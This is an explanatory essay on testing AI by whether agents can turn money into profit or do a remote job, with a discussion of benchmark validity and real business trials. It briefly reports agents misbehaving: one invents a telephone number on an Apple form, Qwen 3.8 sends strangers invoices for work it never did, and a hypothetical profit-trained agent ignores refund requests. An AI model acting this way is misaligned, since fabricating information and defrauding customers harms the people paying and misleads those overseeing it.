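# Testing AI by whether it can make money or hold a remote job

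## What the two tests ask and why they were proposed

Two proposed tests of artificial intelligence (AI) would judge a system by economic results instead of exam scores. In the first, an AI system receives a budget and has to turn it into a profit with little human help. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed the best-known version in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), in which the system starts with $100,000. In the second, the system has to do the whole job of a remote employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast such a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness* (2024).

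Both tests concern AI agents, which are built on language models. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can fittingly continue any text it receives. On its own, it answers a message and stops. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, email or a bank account, and it takes many steps towards a goal. For example, it might write to a supplier, read the reply, compare the price with the budget, and then place an order or write to another supplier.

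People hope either test will show how general an agent's ability is. Generality is the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, as opposed to skill at the tasks that developers built or trained a system for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) illustrates the difference with an imaginary "Kludge AI", which engineers assemble from the best specialised programs of the day. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The essay concedes that individual people have a similar profile, but the Kludge AI may be unable to apply what it learned in one field to another, or to solve a more or less arbitrary problem in surroundings nobody prepared it for. A machine that can do these things is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

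The mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one of them a machine, and tries to tell which is which. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing this game with an "employment test", which a program would pass if it could fully automate economically important jobs, from receptionist to financial examiner. By 2023 Suleyman thought that language models were on the verge of passing Turing's test, and that this revealed little about what they could achieve in the world. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a post on the blog amistrongeryet, said the key question about AI was now whether it can "hold down a job".

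### Why high benchmark scores leave doubts

Researchers mostly measure AI with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually one a computer can apply, so anyone can run different models on it and compare the results. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) cite the statistician David Donoho, who called such shared targets the "secret sauce" of fifty years of progress. The paper also gives one of the fullest accounts of where benchmarks fail.

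A benchmark task must be precisely stated, markable by a program, and short and cheap enough to attempt hundreds of times. These properties also make a task useful for reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, in which a developer has the model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to a high score. Because this method requires precise tasks and automatic marking, training runs have come to look like benchmarks, and some software platforms serve for both. Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, also leak into the text used for training. A high score may therefore reflect broad skill or practice on near-copies of the test, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

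Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its designers intend. In one of their examples, from medicine, a model that always guesses scores higher on multiple-choice questions than one that sometimes declines to answer. A developer trying to raise the score will therefore encourage guessing, which does harm in a clinic.

Another difficulty is that people who design exams for humans assume every candidate has the basic features of human intelligence, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in work for the OECD. An accountancy exam doesn't need to test whether candidates can remember last week's meeting or will ask about an instruction that makes no sense, because nearly every human candidate does both. The examiner cannot assume that an AI system that passes also has these untested abilities.

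Running a business or doing a job consists largely of things that benchmarks leave out. A shopkeeper doesn't get a complete statement of the task and may not learn for weeks whether a decision was good. The outcome also depends on suppliers, customers and colleagues who have their own aims. Shunyu Yao, a researcher who worked on several well-known agents and benchmarks, described two more differences in *The Second Half* (2025). Evaluators usually have an agent work alone from the instruction to the final answer, while a worker would go back and ask questions. Evaluators also treat the tasks, perhaps 500 of them, as independent and average the results, but a worker does tasks in sequence. An agent that offends a customer on Monday has to deal with the same customer on Tuesday, and one that learns how the firm keeps its records should be quicker the second time. An average over separate problems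 cannot capture either effect. Yao thought these differences were a likely reason why AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and passed professional exams while the economy had barely changed.

Benchmarks can also understate an AI's ability. An agent may fail an item because it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors), exceeds a limit on requests or gets stuck on a badly built menu, none of which reveals much about the ability being tested. Benchmarks also miss what a model can do with a generous budget. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini used agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor, and the result could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The work took weeks of agent time and about $20,000. Repeating such an attempt hundreds of times to get an average would be too expensive, so benchmarks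 stay small.

Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a few long, messy tasks, mostly in real settings, and researchers assess it by closely reading the records of what it did. People may step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability being tested. In the first trial, they asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, after one avoidable intervention when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The trial cost roughly $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and almost all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a telephone number for one of Apple's forms. An automated test that checked only whether the app was published would have recorded a pass and missed both the wasted money and the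 false number.

Profit tests and job tests belong to this family and share its weaknesses. With only a few runs, two attempts by the same model can differ more than two models do, so the results rank models poorly. One success under good conditions shows that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. Nobody can repeat the test on equal terms a year later, because the internet, and so the information available to the agent, will have changed. These weaknesses are serious, and they explain why benchmarks are still used to compare models. Profit and job tests are probably still worth using for the narrower purpose of finding out whether an agent can run something in the world.

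### Conjectures proved, businesses in the red

By December 2026, language models had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They did much worse at running small real businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven leading models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none had any revenue, and the experiment had cost about $2,800 in charges for running the models and $360 in purchases. In a later trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents started fifteen online businesses, and every one lost money.

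Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, also has a simulated test, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages an imaginary vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. The difference between this result and those of the real start-ups may partly reflect the time and task each was given, as well as the difficulty of operating in the real world. Few human founders would show a profit after three days, and the real start-ups had only a few days and had to think of something to sell, while the simulated business has a year and a product already chosen.

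One real business also went well, at least by its operator's account. Andon Labs installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year he doubted that humans could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, but the claim is not implausible, because an office machine's customers are already in the building, while a new website has to find its own. On present evidence, agents can keep a simple, established business going. It is doubtful that they can build one from nothing in a few days, and the trials have been too short to show much about what they would do with a few months.

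### What would count as a signpost

People who disagree about AI can each read this record as supporting their own view. A signpost is meant to prevent that by giving them an observable result that both sides agree in advance will count for or against a view of where AI is heading. The agreement has to come first because, once the result is known, it is easy to dismiss a success as trivial or a failure as unimportant.

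Engineers have reached earlier milestones for AI without building the general intelligence those milestones were supposed to reveal. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort, although they added that some trick might produce one without teaching anyone much about thought. The mathematician I. J. Good was bolder in 1976, when he wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace" of an ultra-intelligent machine. Computers overtook the best players in the 1990s, but a 2013 MIRI essay still put AGI several decades away. The essay adds that a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a driverless car as proof of general intelligence, but Google's engineers got theirs to work partly by mapping almost every road in advance.

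An AI could also pass an economic test by a method that no one would call intelligent, but this matters less. Chess programs that won by brute calculation changed little outside chess. If an agent does an accountant's entire job by an unintelligent method, the employer still gets the work done, and the effect on wages and hiring is the same. This is roughly why Suleyman set aside whether a machine is intelligent and asked what it can do. A sceptic can accept such a test without accepting any theory of machine minds. The sceptic may also trust the judges, because customers who pay for a product are usually not trying to make an AI developer look good.

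People who expect AI to transform the economy also have reasons to agree. Their view implies that agents will earn money and do jobs, and some have given dates. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the world was on course to have systems by 2027 that could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. Believers also tend to think that short, cheap benchmarks understate what models can do, and a trial lasting months with a proper budget would address that complaint. Kapoor and colleagues observe that researchers with starkly different views of where AI is going are dissatisfied with benchmarks.

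The agreement could still break down over details, because a sceptic may attribute a profit to luck and a believer may blame a loss on a bank that would not open an account. Unless the parties fix the budget, the length of the trial and the permitted human help beforehand, an economic result will be as easy to dismiss as a chess victory.

### The two tests side by side

A money test gives an AI agent a budget and scores it by the profit it makes. In a whole-job trial, an AI takes over all the duties of a real job, and the experimenters compare it with a human in the same job.

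| | Money test | Whole-job trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI gets | A budget, a deadline, and the accounts and tools it needs to trade | A post in an existing organisation, with its documents, software and colleagues |
| What it has to do | Find something to sell and people who will buy it | Everything the job involves, including projects that last for weeks |
| What counts as the score | Profit at the deadline | Performance across all the duties, set against that of a human |
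| Who judges | Customers, by paying or not paying | The employer and the people who rely on the work |

Outsiders can check an agent's profit against a bank statement, but the figure doesn't show how the agent earned it. One of the models in the Bottleneck Labs trial, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The experimenters voided them. If the recipients had paid, the model would have won by a wide margin on any ranking by revenue alone, so a money test needs someone to read the records as well as check the balance.

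An employer is more likely to notice that sort of conduct, because colleagues see the work as it happens. But the employer's verdict is also more subjective, and it depends on which job the experimenters choose and how good the human in it is. Davis argues that a new technology often transforms the process it enters instead of doing what people did before, which is a particular problem for this test. A firm might gain a great deal by reorganising its work around an agent that would fail as a replacement for any single employee.

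## The proposal to turn $100,000 into $1 million

Suleyman proposed his "modern Turing test" in *MIT Technology Review* in July 2023 and again two months later in his book *The Coming Wave*. To pass, an AI must carry out an instruction to "go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" with an investment of only $100,000. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the book's version, which names Amazon as the platform.

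Suleyman cared less about the money than about what an AI would have to do to get it. According to Fortune (2023), he complained that the original Turing test does not show whether a system can plan over long periods. Running a retail business requires that kind of planning, and the accounts roughly measure how well the planning went. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), an interview about the book, he said the goal was "not necessarily to make money" and that he was using the dollar as a unit of measurement.

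### The steps and the permitted human help

In the interview, Suleyman described how an AI might do this. It would look online for what people like and dislike, invent a product to suit them, and negotiate the price and design details with a manufacturer, perhaps in China. It would then sell the product on Amazon or a similar site and have the supplier send each order directly to the customer (drop-shipping). It would also produce the marketing materials. In his essay, he also has the AI deal with logistics hubs, negotiate contracts and run the advertising campaigns.

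No single step is remarkable, and GPT-4 could already outline a strategy and draft advertising copy in 2023. The steps are hard to combine because each depends on the others. If the manufacturer raises its price by $2, the agent may have to charge more, which may put off the customers it chose the product for, and then the advertising has to change too. Suleyman called the missing ability "hierarchical planning", which means dividing a goal into smaller ones and keeping them all directed at the same end. He thought a successful system would also need a reliable memory and up-to-date information about things like components.

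In the essay, Suleyman lets a human "approve various points", open a bank account and sign documents, provided that the AI does all the work. In the interview he was stricter, allowing only a little intervention "where there are legal requirements". The difference matters because a person who approves a product design may be supplying commercial judgement that the AI lacks.

He was also uneasy about anyone actually running the test. He thought agents completing tasks in the real world raised serious security and ethical problems, and that there should be a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone launched such a system.

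### Artificial capable intelligence

A successful system would have what Suleyman calls artificial capable intelligence (ACI), meaning AI that can achieve complex goals in the world with minimal oversight. *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, places ACI between present-day AI and AGI, which it defines as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. ACI can handle many kinds of complicated work without coming close to that standard.

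He preferred the term because he thought the debate in 2023 had split between the AI already on people's phones and a speculative superintelligence that might arrive someday, and that both sides were overlooking what would come in between. An AI that could run most of a company under a small team of managers would threaten a great many jobs, even if it wasn't conscious and couldn't do everything a human can. The same ability could help somebody win an election or break into a rival's computers. In a passage of the book quoted in P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence*, he asks readers not to get "too distracted by questions of consciousness" and to concentrate on what AI will be able to do in the next few years.

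According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper listed ACI among frameworks for defining AGI, although Suleyman had meant it as something short of AGI.

The concept's weak point is its assumption that abilities will arrive in a particular order. AI has done much better at mathematics than at business, so it is quite possible that it will surpass the smartest humans at most intellectual work before it can reliably sell a product. ACI is probably more useful as the name of an ability than of a stage before AGI.

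### What Suleyman forecast, and for when

Reports of Suleyman's forecast range from two years to five because he made several forecasts, not all about the same thing. In his July 2023 essay, he wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away", which makes July 2025 the earliest date. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reported that he expected AI to create and sell products autonomously within two years, which makes July 2025 the latest date instead.

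Suleyman forecast in the book that an AI would pass within a year if people stepped in occasionally, and "probably fully autonomously within three to five years". Counted from publication in September 2023, the first deadline was September 2024 and the second falls between September 2026 and September 2028.

At a panel in Davos in January 2024, Mustafa Suleyman said AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, Business Insider reported. But he was describing a much easier test than turning $100,000 into $1 million. The World Economic Forum (2024) quotes him as asking whether an AI could act "like an entrepreneur", inventing a product, manufacturing it and selling it "to make a profit". He mentioned no sum, so any profit would pass. According to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, Suleyman later expected the necessary abilities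 to come into view by 2027.

The one-year forecast was almost certainly wrong, since agents with far smaller budgets and no target to reach were still losing money in the public trials of 2026. In the essay, he wrote only that it could happen within two years, so that estimate cannot be wrong in the same way. His forecast of a fully autonomous pass does not expire until September 2028.

In January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, restated the test. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes him as asking whether an agent can "take $100,000 and legally turn it into $1 million". The new word "legally" excludes conduct like that of Qwen 3.8, which invoiced strangers for work it had not done. But this version has no retail platform and no time limit. Under a literal reading, an agent could pass by putting the money into a fund that returned 10%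 a year and waiting 25 years. Suleyman was presumably summarizing the old test, but anyone who wants to use his version as a signpost will have to decide which conditions apply.

### What would count as $1 million

None of Suleyman's versions specifies whether the $1 million is revenue, profit or the final balance. Suppose an agent sells 60,000 desk lamps online over six months at $40 each. Each lamp costs $11 to make and ship, and the marketplace charges $9 to sell and deliver it. Advertising costs $290,000, bringing the total to $1,490,000. Running the model costs another $24,000, about what six months would cost at the average daily rate in Bottleneck Labs' trial of seven models. For simplicity, the example leaves out tax, unsold lamps and returns.

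| Reading of "$1 million" | Calculation | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60,000 × $40 | $2,400,000 | Pass |
| Final balance, if the developer pays for the model | $100,000 + $2,400,000 − $1,490,000 | $1,010,000 | Pass |
| Final balance, if the agent pays for the model | $1,010,000 − $24,000 | $986,000 | Fail |
| Profit, if the developer pays for the model | $2,400,000 − $1,490,000 | $910,000 | Fail |
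| Profit, if the agent pays for the model | $910,000 − $24,000 | $886,000 | Fail |

The phrase "make $1 million" most naturally means making a profit of that size, which is how The Decoder reported it. "Turn" $100,000 into $1 million suggests a final balance, and Verdict described an AI that would grow the money to $1 million. Suleyman's phrase to Diamandis, a "10X return on investment", could mean either. Revenue is the least useful reading, because an agent could reach $1 million in sales while losing money if it resold goods for slightly less than it paid.

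A real trial has already shown this sort of ambiguity. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business—and Lost $447* describes an agent that took over a small iPhone app for 24 hours, with unlimited use of the model. The agent earned nothing, and its funds fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. The $447 in the title must therefore include something that isn't reflected in those balances.

The result can also depend on how long "a few months" is. Each lamp costs about $16 to make and advertise and brings in $31 after the marketplace's charges, so the agent's money nearly doubles with each batch. If a batch takes six weeks from order to sale, the agent needs four batches, or about five and a half months, to sell all 60,000 lamps. After three months it would have sold two batches and have less than $400,000.

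A loan would speed this up. With an extra $300,000 on the first day, the agent could sell the same 60,000 lamps in two batches and make the same profit, before interest, in three months. Suleyman does not say whether the agent may borrow or raise money from investors. If investors paid $900,000 for shares in the lamp business at the start, the account would hold $1 million before the agent had ordered any lamps. The agent would then meet a target based on the final balance but not one based on profit, because investors' money is not profit.

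The original wording seems to rule out trading in shares, since a brokerage account is not a retail web platform, but the 2026 wording does not. When Suleyman first announced the test, Hackaday (2023) suggested that an Excel script for studying mutual funds might be enough. An ordinary fund does not grow tenfold in a few months, so the script would have to gamble. But a fair bet that pays back ten times the stake succeeds one time in ten, so someone who gave ten agents $100,000 each could expect one of them to pass.

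Diamandis argues that an AI has already passed. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI agent that posted on the social network X. The agent promoted GOAT, a cryptocurrency that had begun as a joke, and Diamandis says the value of the agent's wallet rose to more than $1 million. Truth Terminal had no product, manufacturer or retail platform, so it clearly fails the 2023 test. It has a better claim to have passed under the 2026 wording, if the market value of a cryptocurrency counts as money. That is doubtful, because selling a large holding of such a coin tends to drive down its price.

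A usable rule would probably require $1 million in profit from customers, after the cost of the model, within a stated number of months.

### Other versions of the test

People who bet on forecasts have had to write rules of this kind to decide who won. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the question *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* requires an AI to make $1 million in net income within 12 months from at most $100,000. The AI must make the final decisions. It may hire a designer, for example, but must decide for itself whether the design is good enough. Its owners may perform only acts that the law reserves for humans. These rules settle most ambiguities, although they include nothing about loans or the cost of the model.

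Manifold traders at one point put the chance of this happening by August 2026 at 15%. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"* (2024) uses the essay's exact instruction and allows until the end of 2029. Its 64 forecasters put the chance at only 13%, although more than three extra years should make success more likely. They may have taken "a few months" to mean much less than 12 months, but the Manifold figure also came from only 11 traders and deserves little weight.

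Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* is a cheaper version that starts with $100, so far more people could afford to try it. The AI has to multiply its money by a hundred instead of ten, but one freelancer could earn $10,000. The rules exclude trading, gambling and any other activity in which someone could run many agents and wait for one to get lucky. They also require every payment to be voluntary, so an agent that stole the money would fail. Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench has no threshold, and its agents compete to make the largest profit.

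The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set a far higher bar in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He wrote that existing AI was nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human intervention. If people were like current AI, he suggested, they could do some of the work of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together.

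Byrnes gives no starting budget or deadline, and he measures revenue, so a company that lost money every year could qualify. He also allows none of the help that Suleyman permits, not even with a signature. He was giving an example of what AI could not yet do, and it is a good reminder of how much AI has left to achieve beyond answering exam questions. But it would be an unreasonable test of general intelligence, since hardly any humans could pass.

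The example does separate two views of where AI is heading. Byrnes expects that language models will never carry out projects like this, however much they improve, and that some other kind of AI eventually will. If a language model built such a company, he would be wrong. We would learn much less from a failure, at least for some time, because even very good founders usually need years to reach $1 billion in revenue.

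## Whether profit is evidence of general ability

Suleyman said he was using the dollar as a unit of measurement. He wanted to measure an agent's ability to plan and act in the open world, and it isn't obvious that profit measures this. Kapoor and colleagues found the same problem of construct validity in benchmarks.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the classic account by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the problem arises whenever a test is supposed to measure a quality that is "not 'operationally defined'". A ruler measures length directly, but nothing measures general ability directly, so a tester has to observe something else and argue that it indicates that ability. An investor who only wants to know whether an AI makes a profit doesn't need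 this argument, but a tester needs it to use profit as a measure of how general AI has become.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of validity to check. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the quality it is meant to measure, and ecological validity if it resembles the real world. Its results should also agree with other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and agree less well with tests of something else (discriminant validity). A profit test has obvious ecological validity because its customers and suppliers are real, but the other kinds are harder to check.

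Benchmarks also often fail tests of whether they measure what they claim to. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half came with any evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that model rankings agreed about as much between tests of supposedly different abilities as between tests of the same ability. One test of social bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

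The closest evidence on whether economic performance follows general ability comes from Zhu (2026), who analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?*. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require many steps with tools. Zhu held out each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and a more elaborate summary explained 81%. Models that do well on academic tests therefore mostly do well on imitations of paid work, which gives some support to using economic results as evidence of general ability. But scores also rise with a model's release date, so part of the agreement may only show that newer models are better at everything. None of the four benchmarks requires a model to find a paying customer, and trials with real businesses cannot yet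 fill this gap. All seven models in the Bottleneck Labs trial earned nothing, so they cannot be ranked by revenue.

### The argument, premise by premise

Without better statistics, the case for the test rests on an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Making money in an open market takes many different skills.
2. No narrow system has all of these skills.
3. Nobody can memorise the market, because prices, customers and rivals keep changing.
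4. Therefore, an AI that makes a profit has general ability.

A program can make money without the many skills that the business Suleyman described would take. An arbitrage program, for example, buys something on one market and immediately sells it for more on another. Suppose a coin costs $100 on one exchange and sells for $100.50 on another, and each exchange charges 0.1%. The program keeps about 30 cents per coin. If it could reinvest everything, it would turn $100,000 into $1 million in about 770 rounds, without making a product or persuading a customer. In practice, other programs close such price gaps quickly, but one that found enough of them would pass Suleyman's test without understanding anything about business.

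The owner of a scarce asset doesn't need many skills either. Someone with the only car park beside a stadium can do almost everything badly and still make money. In a money test, the scarce asset is more likely to be something the developer supplies without thinking about it, such as a famous name, a large following or a model that nobody else can use.

A fraudster can skip the hardest parts of business. An agent that takes payment for lamps and never sends them doesn't need a manufacturer or happy customers. The deception can be very crude. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes bots that promote joke cryptocurrencies with slogans such as "TO THE MOON!!!" Some fraud is sophisticated, and an agent that deceived an experienced buyer would show a real and worrying ability, but it would still show a narrower range of abilities than an agent that sold the same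 lamps honestly.

Even if no narrow system has all the skills, one can make money without them. A marketplace will take the payments, store the goods and deliver them for a fee. In financial markets, a program may need only one skill. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, compared narrow trading programs with systems built on language models. Most of the narrow programs used 52 figures calculated from past prices and trading volumes to predict which of ten cryptocurrencies would rise. On data from 2025, when Bitcoin fell by about 8%, 23 of 24 such programs would have made a profit, while none of the systems built on language models would have.

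Yu and colleagues then had 14 of the systems trade with simulated money at live prices from June to September 2026. MacroHFT, a program that could only adjust its holding of a single cryptocurrency, gained 38.1%. A trader built on Qwen, a general language model, gained 37.8%. Buying and holding Bitcoin would have gained 30.4%. Nobody could tell from these profits alone whether MacroHFT or the Qwen trader could also do other tasks, such as writing a letter.

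The same experiment supports the premise that nobody can memorise the market. Eight of the narrow programs that had done well on the 2025 data were then tested in the simulated trading, and their median return fell from a gain of 36% to a loss of about 10%. Four systems then traded with real money for four weeks. Only Qwen made a profit, of 3.7%, while Bitcoin rose by 11.6%. Very high returns on old data are therefore weak evidence. This includes the 355% return that *Sentiment trading with large language models* (2024) reports for a strategy of buying shares after good news and selling them after bad news.

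Retail changes more slowly than cryptocurrency prices, however. Many guides explain how to find a manufacturer, write a product page and answer complaints, and a language model has probably trained on many of them. An agent that follows such guides isn't cheating, since human shopkeepers do the same, but its profit would be weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar situations.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still be too strong. Profit is a total, so a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. In the earlier desk lamp example, the agent sold 60,000 lamps and made $910,000 before paying for the model. If it had negotiated badly and paid $2 more per lamp, it would still have made $790,000, and nobody could have told from the accounts that it was bad at negotiating.

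In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, learning, attention and social cognition. They propose testing each one separately and comparing the results with those of a sample of people. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some things most people can do. Making a profit doesn't rule out such a weakness, because the business may never have depended on that faculty.

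Business also covers only part of what people do with their minds, so an agent that excels at selling lamps might still be a hopeless teacher. In a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) credit Suleyman with choosing a complex, realistic task. But they consider his test narrower than OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They reserve "Competent AGI" for a system that matches at least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

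### Truth Terminal, the AI that people paid to watch

Customers may also buy because the seller is an AI. This is probably the best explanation for the money made by Truth Terminal, which Diamandis says passed Suleyman's test.

Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in New Zealand. According to *Slop World* (2025), an article in Pirate Wires, he began in early 2024 by drawing Anthropic's model Claude Opus into strange conversations. He then left two copies of it talking to each other and published the results. In one exchange, they invented a religion based on a notorious obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey later trained another model on his own conversations with Claude to make a copy of himself, but a mistake in the data produced a crude, attention-seeking version obsessed with the new religion. He gave it an account on X.

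The account had a few dozen followers when Andreessen discovered it, according to The Information. He joked with it in public before giving it the $50,000. In October 2024, after Truth Terminal posted about "Goatseus Maximus", an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency with that name, GOAT, on a site where anyone can issue one. Andreessen also credits an anonymous developer with the coin in Horowitz and Andreessen's *Truth Terminal* (2024). Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, apparently without any prompting from Ayrey. According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), all the GOAT in existence was worth more than $500 million within just over a week, and $1.3 billion at its peak.

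Truth Terminal's own share came to more than $1 million, and much of its wealth seems to have come from gifts. People issued thousands of other coins in its honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping the publicity would raise their price. This worked for Fartcoin, which an unidentified person launched from a chatbot's idea. Fortune (2024) reported in December that it had reached $1 billion.

Truth Terminal was clearly good at attracting attention, which is a useful commercial skill, but there is less evidence that it had any others. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, Ayrey said that it "reasons like a toddler" and that he chose among its possible outputs, so part of the judgement was his. *Slop World* reports that after somebody threatened to throw Truth Terminal into a bathtub with a microwave, it posted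 about a coin. Ayrey installed a filter to limit its dealings with cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and later set up a foundation in which human custodians help it to make contracts.

The value of a coin like GOAT depends largely on the story attached to it, which here was that an AI had invented a religion and was getting rich. A human comedian with the same jokes would probably have earned much less, and so would the hundredth AI with a joke religion. An AI running an ordinary business, such as a lamp shop, could benefit in the same way if newspapers reported on it and people bought the lamps as souvenirs.

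### Creating value, taking it, and training for profit

A bank balance doesn't show whether money was made by creating value or by taking it from others. Suppose a lamp costs about $25 to make, advertise and deliver, and a customer who would have paid $60 buys it for $40. The sale creates $35 of value, of which the customer gets $20 and the seller $15. If the seller takes the $40 and sends nothing, it gains only what the customer loses. Trading in joke cryptocurrencies is closer to the second case, because early buyers can profit only if later ones pay more.

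An article on the technology site Gizmodo made a similar objection to Suleyman's proposal, arguing that an AI's product might sell without being any good or helping anyone. The objection is mainly about what the test rewards, but it also bears on general ability. To create value in retail, an agent has to find out what people want and supply it, which usually takes more skills than tricking them. But creating value is only loosely connected to general ability. An arbitrage program, for example, has only one skill, but it creates a little value by bringing prices into line.

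Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, makes the difficulty worse. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. At present, a shop that makes money is usually fairly well run. If developers train agents to maximise profit, they will strengthen whatever raises the balance, including conduct that has nothing to do with running a shop well. Suppose 5% of the 60,000 lamp buyers want their money back. An agent could save $120,000 without any skill by ignoring them all. Morris and colleagues raised a similar concern when they warned that a test aimed only at financial profit could introduce alignment risks, in which an AI pursues a goal its developers did not really want.

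Profit is harder to inflate than an exam score in one respect, because customers have to pay real money. But customers can only punish bad conduct they notice, and in a trial of a few months many will notice too late to affect the result.

### Why a capable agent might fail

A failure is even harder to interpret than a profit. When Suleyman announced his test, Hackaday pointed out that "most of us aren't intelligent, either" by that measure, and that people who have already made $1 million often start another company that fails. Most good surgeons and shopkeepers would probably not turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so an agent that falls short may be no less able than they are.

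The main reason is competition. If an agent makes $15 on every lamp, other sellers have a reason to copy the lamp and charge less for it. Suppose they force the price down from $40 to $25, and the agent still sells 60,000 lamps with the same costs. Its profit falls from $910,000 to $10,000. The agent is as capable as before, and it may have done well to make any profit.

Competition also makes the test harder as AI improves. The first agent that can spot a gap in the market has an advantage over human sellers who missed it. Once thousands of sellers use the same model, they are likely to find the same gap at about the same time and lose that advantage. Profit, like a chess player's ranking, depends on how good the competitors are, so a player can improve and still fall in the rankings if everyone else improves faster.

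This already makes stock market results hard to interpret. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that language models can beat the market, but not reliably when they run on their own. With simple prompts, their advice gave inconsistent results. The models may not have been good enough, or prices may already have reflected their advice, since any investor can type a simple prompt. The returns alone cannot show which explanation is right.

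AI could therefore become very useful to the economy while AI sellers earn very little. If every lamp seller used agents to cut costs by $5, competition would turn most of the saving into lower prices rather than higher profits. The strength of this effect is uncertain, because better agents may also think of products that nobody sells yet. But it means that results from different years are not comparable. If an agent passed in 2027 and a better one failed in 2030, the failure might be due only to new rivals.

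### How much of the argument can be saved

Defenders of the test can answer many of these objections by restricting the kinds of business allowed. The agent would have to sell a product or service to customers, and could not trade, gamble or live off an asset that someone gave it. This excludes the arbitrage program and the owner of the car park. It also narrows the test, so a pass is better evidence that the agent can run a shop than that it can make money in general.

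They can also require the AI to deal honestly and refund customers who did not get what they paid for. Customers who buy because the seller is an AI are a harder problem. Hiding that fact would remove the novelty, but would be hard to reconcile with a rule about honesty. It is probably better to avoid publicity and give more weight to repeat orders, since few people who buy for the novelty will buy again.

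The most useful change is to require success in several unrelated markets. An agent might have to sell lamps, keep the books of small firms and organise walking tours. An agent that had only one good trick, or had been lucky once, would be unlikely to succeed at all three. Burnell and colleagues recommend that testers of cognitive abilities use varied tasks and keep them secret from developers. Likewise, if the testers chose the markets only after the developer had finished training the agent, the developer could not tailor the agent to those markets, which would reduce the damage from Goodhart's law.

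Finally, the testers can compare the agent with people who are given the same budget, rules and markets at the same time. Morris and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define their levels of AGI, by the share of skilled adults that a system outperforms. The test then doesn't need a target of $1 million. Because the people face the same competition as the agent, it also matters much less that making money gets harder or easier over time.

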